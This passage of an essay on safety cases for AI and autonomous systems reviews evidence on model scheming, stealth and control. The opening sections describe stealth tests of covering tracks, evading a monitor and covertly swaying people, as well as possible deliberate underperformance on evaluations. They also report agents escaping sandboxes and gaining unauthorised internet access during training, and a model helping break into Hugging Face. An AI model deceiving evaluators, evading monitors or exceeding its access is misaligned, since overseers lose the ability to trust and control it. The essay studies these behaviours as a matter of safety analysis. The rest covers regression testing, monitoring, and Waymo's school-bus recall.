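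They thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past an active monitor. Two others pointed weakly the other way. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

A model could also have failed on purpose. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument to rule it out. In the standard inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, the model must fail even after the developer has trained it to succeed at the tasks. Such training would make deliberate failure harder.

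The reviewers cited two accidents to dispute the first part of the argument. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required exceptional stealth, because in each case one bad change got through ordinary controls.

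CrowdStrike is the better example because losses above $1 billion were one of the reviewers' criteria for severe harm, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Neither accident involved an agent trying to escape notice, so they don't show how much stealth a scheming model would need. But they do undermine the premise behind Google DeepMind's demanding standard for stealth, which is that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

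None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They praised the company for structuring the document clearly and publishing its tests. The company had listed many of the doubts itself and said the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

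Developers of newer models may be unable to use an inability argument. A developer can hardly claim that a model can't hack if it has helped to break into Hugging Face. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue next that control measures will contain a capable model, then that the model will behave well although it could do harm, and eventually to rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. The argument from control depends on barriers like the sandboxes that failed in July. The argument that the model will behave well comes close to claiming that it has no hidden objective, which nobody can yet establish.

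In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs. The finished model would not exist yet, so the developer would have no test results for it and would have to argue from earlier models, the training environment and its plans for stopping the run. An early case still makes sense, because training can itself do harm. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access during training runs in May, before any release decision. Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome the earlier start, but they warn against treating a training case as a separate document, because choices made in training affect every later risk.

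### Who has to prove what

Most people in this debate accept that the developer should make the case for safety, but they disagree about how much doubt may remain when the developer goes ahead.

Google DeepMind accepted provisional evidence in responding to its own list of doubts, and there are respectable reasons for doing so. Buhl and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems, and they value safety cases partly because developers can change their methods as knowledge improves. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems do work that people or older software used to do without any formal certificate, so the practical question is often whether the new system is worse. That question is fair for a system that handles refunds, but it is less useful for a model that can attack thousands of companies at once, because no earlier system has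 a record that people have accepted.

Safety engineers want AI developers to meet the standards of other critical systems. For systems that can cause severe harm, Barrett and colleagues cite failure probabilities of around one in a billion. No known method can demonstrate a probability that low by testing an opaque system from outside. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that flight tests are only one step. They say AI developers tend instead to finish a model, look for problems, and call it safe if they find none.

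A developer could object that no current frontier model would pass. That may be the right result for unguarded use in a critical role, and the developer can still limit what the model may do or put a simpler component in control. Another objection is that the engineers' own method is poorly tested. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are. Feakins and colleagues argue convincingly, though, that because AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in aviation and nuclear power, they can't use the name and leave out the methods.

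Other critics worry that writing the document will replace the safety work. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for assembling reasons to support a decision already made. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly worry about AI developers who adopt the term "safety case" without its requirements. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired.

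Both sides could be right about different safety cases. One written in the last week before release will probably do what Greenblatt fears, but if a case has already led engineers to change the design, it has done some good regardless of its final wording.

AI increases the danger of paper safety, because a model can write a fluent safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to show that they understand the decision. They would explain the argument, predict what the system will do in new circumstances, say what would change the conclusion, and record what they don't understand. The researchers worked through two scenarios and devised tests of this kind, but have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

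Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, the counter-cases in the Google DeepMind review served much the same purpose and raised doubts that the company had not listed. One review can't show that the practice works in general, but its results matter more than the term's history in deciding whether to try it.

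### What the law asks for, and who checks

Neither of the two best-known laws on frontier models requires the kind of safety case these engineers describe. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law, but no independent reviewer has to agree that the argument in the developer's published risk report is sound. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.

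The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, including some in hiring and education, which will apply from December 2027. A provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a check that its system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do this check itself. A system that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, but Singh and colleagues note that the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. They also warn against treating participation in a regulatory sandbox, a trial that an authority supervises, as proof that the technology is safe.

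Staff who check their own company's AI system have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack the data they need. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that outside specialists examine both a system's results and the process that produced it, at several points in the system's life. They tried a prototype on a system that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the prototype. But their definition of a third party requires only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify.

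A review also takes time that a developer in a hurry may not want to give. Six people spent about four person-months on a single round of comments on Google DeepMind's case. They had little contact with the company, no access to any unpublished hazard analysis, and no legal power to demand one.

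## How long does the evidence stay valid?

Reviewing a safety case can take months, and the developer may replace the system before the review is finished. The results still hold for the old system but may not hold for the new one, because a measured property belongs to one configuration (a particular set of parts, software, settings and surroundings) at one time. The table lists changes that can invalidate a safety claim, with invented examples.

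| What changes | Example | Claim it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the refund agent's model | The agent rejects most false stories about lost parcels |
| Prompt | A manager adds "Avoid arguing with customers" | The agent asks for proof of purchase |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can now issue store credit | No customer gets more than $200 for one complaint |
| Firmware | An update makes the arm brake more gently | The arm stops within 0.5 seconds |
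| Sensors | Dust builds up on a camera lens | The arm's software can tell a box from a hand |
| Surroundings | Somebody puts a table beside the arm | The arm cannot trap a hand |
| Users | The factory takes on teenage trainees | The force limit is low enough for everyone at the station |
| Attackers' knowledge | Someone posts a message that talks the agent into refunds | Customers rarely obtain refunds by deception |

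New surroundings, new users and better-informed attackers can invalidate a safety claim even if nobody changes the system, so an unchanged version number does not show that old results still apply. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems under a British defence contract, advise developers to look for such changes by comparing incident reports with the assumptions in the safety case. If the safety case for the packing arm assumes that a worker crosses the light curtain once a day, and the log shows forty crossings a day, the arm has forty times as many chances to stop late as the safety case assumed.

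### What to measure again after a change

After a change, engineers first work out which claims depended on the changed part. They then repeat the measurements behind those claims and give a reason for keeping the others. The table shows these steps for two changes. In one, the factory replaces the camera on the packing arm's wrist with a sharper one. In the other, the refund agent gets a tool for issuing store credit.

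| Claim | How the change could affect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The curtain detects anyone who crosses it | The new camera's cable could hang in front of a beam | Inspect the cable, then keep the old result |
| The arm stops within 0.5 seconds | Larger images could slow the computer that passes on the stop signal | Time the stops again under the heaviest computing load |
| The arm presses with no more than 100 newtons | The camera's housing is a new hard surface | Measure contacts at the wrist again; keep the rest if the total weight is within the tested load |
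| The software can tell a box from a hand | It learned from the old camera's images | Repeat all the tests |
| The server rejects refunds over $200 | It should not, if the refund code is the same | Compare the code, send a few requests, then keep the old result |
| No customer gets more than $200 for one complaint | Store credit does not pass through the refund check | Add a check on the total, then test it |
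| The agent rejects most false stories | The model now reads a description of the new tool | Repeat all the tests |

The stopping time is the easiest of these to overlook, because a camera isn't obviously connected with brakes. If the larger images raise the stopping time from 0.5 to 0.56 seconds, the formula for placing the curtain gives 1,600 × 0.56 + 128, or 1,024 millimetres, so the existing curtain is 96 millimetres too close. If the stop signal instead goes straight from the curtain to the brakes, the engineer can keep the old timings after checking the wiring.

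An error in a changed part can also make unchanged parts behave wrongly. Yang and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, so the planning software pulled the car over instead of keeping it still.

Old results are harder to keep relying on for a learned component, because any text in a language model's prompt may affect any of its answers. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as when an agent can both read private files and send email. Adding a tenth tool creates nine new pairs to consider.

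Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to compensate with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that performance has not fallen. Somebody should also read every test conversation whose result changed, because the total score can stay the same while the failures get worse. For example, the old and new agents may each fail in 10 of 1,000 conversations, but the new agent may fail in different ones, and those failures may be more serious.

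All this takes time, and if an update closes a security hole, the company may run a greater risk by testing for another month than by installing it now. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend investigating the risks of both updating and not updating. Either way, someone has to revise the safety case and approve it again.

### Can an earlier version's miles count?

A driverless-car company that had to start from zero after every update would never collect enough miles to support a claim about rare crashes. It can count miles from the earlier version if it has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. If the new version is unsafe, then either the old one was unsafe too or the update made it worse. Therefore:

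Pr(new version unsafe) ≤ Pr(old version unsafe) + Pr(update made it worse)

Suppose the old version's record leaves a 2 per cent chance that it was unsafe, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the update made things worse. The chance that the new version is unsafe is then at most 12 per cent. More clean miles on the old version could shrink the 2 per cent but not the 10 per cent. Reducing the 10 per cent requires evidence about the update itself, such as regression tests, an argument that the change affects only one function, or miles driven by the new version.

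Under this assumption, the conservative Bayesian method discussed earlier can count miles driven by the old version as evidence for the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an extension that also uses the assessor's confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when the new version has driven few miles. Both methods rely on the assumption, which engineers still have to justify for each update.

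### Monitoring as continued measurement

Once a system is in use, every trip or refund is another observation, and the developer can track incident rates such as injuries per million miles. Because serious harm is rare, developers also need leading indicators, which are events that tend to become more common before the harm does. Over-limit requests that the server rejects are a leading indicator for the refund agent. No money is lost when the server rejects them, but if they rise from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 50, someone has probably found a way to persuade the model to make them, and the server check is the only protection left.

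The developer should decide in advance what level will trigger action. Suppose a fleet normally has two near misses a month, which occur independently. The table compares two possible trigger levels, both when the rate stays normal and when it triples to six a month.

| Trigger level | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of an alarm in a month at three times the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
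| 4 near misses | 14% | 85% |
| 6 near misses | 1.7% | 55% |

The lower trigger would cause a false alarm about every seven months, and the higher one about every five years. If a near miss could easily have been a death, the lower trigger is worth the interruptions. A sudden drop in near misses is also a reason to investigate, because a broken recorder would cause such a drop.

The developer also has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. For the packing arm, a supervisor could stop the arm and an engineer could save the logs before anyone restarts it. The team would then find the cause and repeat every measurement that the cause puts in doubt. Someone who is not responsible for meeting production targets would approve the restart. Without such a rule, the supervisor has to justify the certain cost of a stoppage by pointing to a harm that has not happened yet.

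Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional audits cannot keep up with software agents that change quickly and may exist only briefly. They propose software that continuously checks operating records against risk thresholds, marks each result as a pass or a fail, and combines the results into a verdict on each claim and system. A failed check can then invalidate the claim it supported. They demonstrated the method by mapping Australian guidance on AI to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also gave the method the top rating on a benchmark they had designed, which is weak evidence that it would prevent harm. A pass or a fail also doesn't show whether a rate is approaching its threshold, so the developer should keep the underlying numbers.

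### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, although they had driven more than 100 million miles by that July.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces one fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. By Waymo's account, the fault did not appear before this release, so miles driven before it were no evidence that the new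 version was free of the fault.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of schedule, and it reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 12 million miles between the first known case and the first corrected car.

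KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that in December Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. The school district in Austin, Texas, had already counted another violation, its twentieth of the school year, on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had attributed only 12 citations to the fault it corrected, so there was probably at least one other cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the district's count at 23 by late January.

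One of the January cases shows how a car could still pass a school bus even if the correction worked. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the case. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the corrected software alone could have missed this failure, because the system on the road also included the remote assistant.

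On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. It noted that most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the update. The inquiry was still open in late November 2026, so NHTSA had not yet decided whether the correction failed.

The regulator's count doesn't show that the update was useless, because it covers far more time after the update than before. As a hypothetical example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the year after, the rate would have fallen from 10 a month to 2.5. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on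 somebody recording and reporting the violation.

Peña's claim was about a rate, so a few more violations could not refute it. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and human drivers may well do worse overall. Testing the claim would require counting violations per encounter with a stopped bus in the same way for Waymo and human drivers. The field data did refute any stronger claim that the update had ended the violations, but they did not refute the narrower claim that Waymo corrected one cause of them. The company reported no collisions from that fault.

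### Does monitoring turn the public into test subjects?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. Government Technology quotes the district's complaint that the company was endangering students "while it attempts to implement a fix". Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a driverless car, children crossing the road have not agreed to help find its faults.

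Developers can reply that some failures appear only in use. Before January, a tester might not have thought to simulate an assistant in another state giving the wrong answer about a bus. Without monitoring, the car would still be on the road and the child would still be exposed, and the fault would last longer.

Releasing an update in stages can limit the harm it causes. Suppose an update causes one dangerous error in every 10,000 trips, and the company takes a week to respond to the first error. A fleet making 100,000 trips a day would make about 70 more errors in that week. If only 1 per cent of the fleet had the update, the expected number would be 0.7.

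*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes confidence bootstrapping, a method that links the size of each stage to an assessor's confidence that the next period will be free of failures. The rule of three gives a rough version of this calculation. After 30,000 trips without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 10,000. At most, another 3,000 trips would then produce 0.3 errors on average, while 3 million could produce 300.

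Releasing software in stages helps only if the early stages include the dangerous situation and somebody notices the failure. In a July trial, for example, the cars would encounter few school buses. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known failure came about a week later, so the more limited use before then had not revealed the fault.

The reply therefore justifies a limited release with monitoring, but it is weaker once the company knows about a particular danger and could avoid it. Waymo could argue that human drivers would replace its cars and pass more buses, but that relies on the comparison nobody has settled yet. Until someone does, the company could keep its cars away from school-bus routes during the hours the district requested, 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., and continue to collect evidence during the rest of the day.
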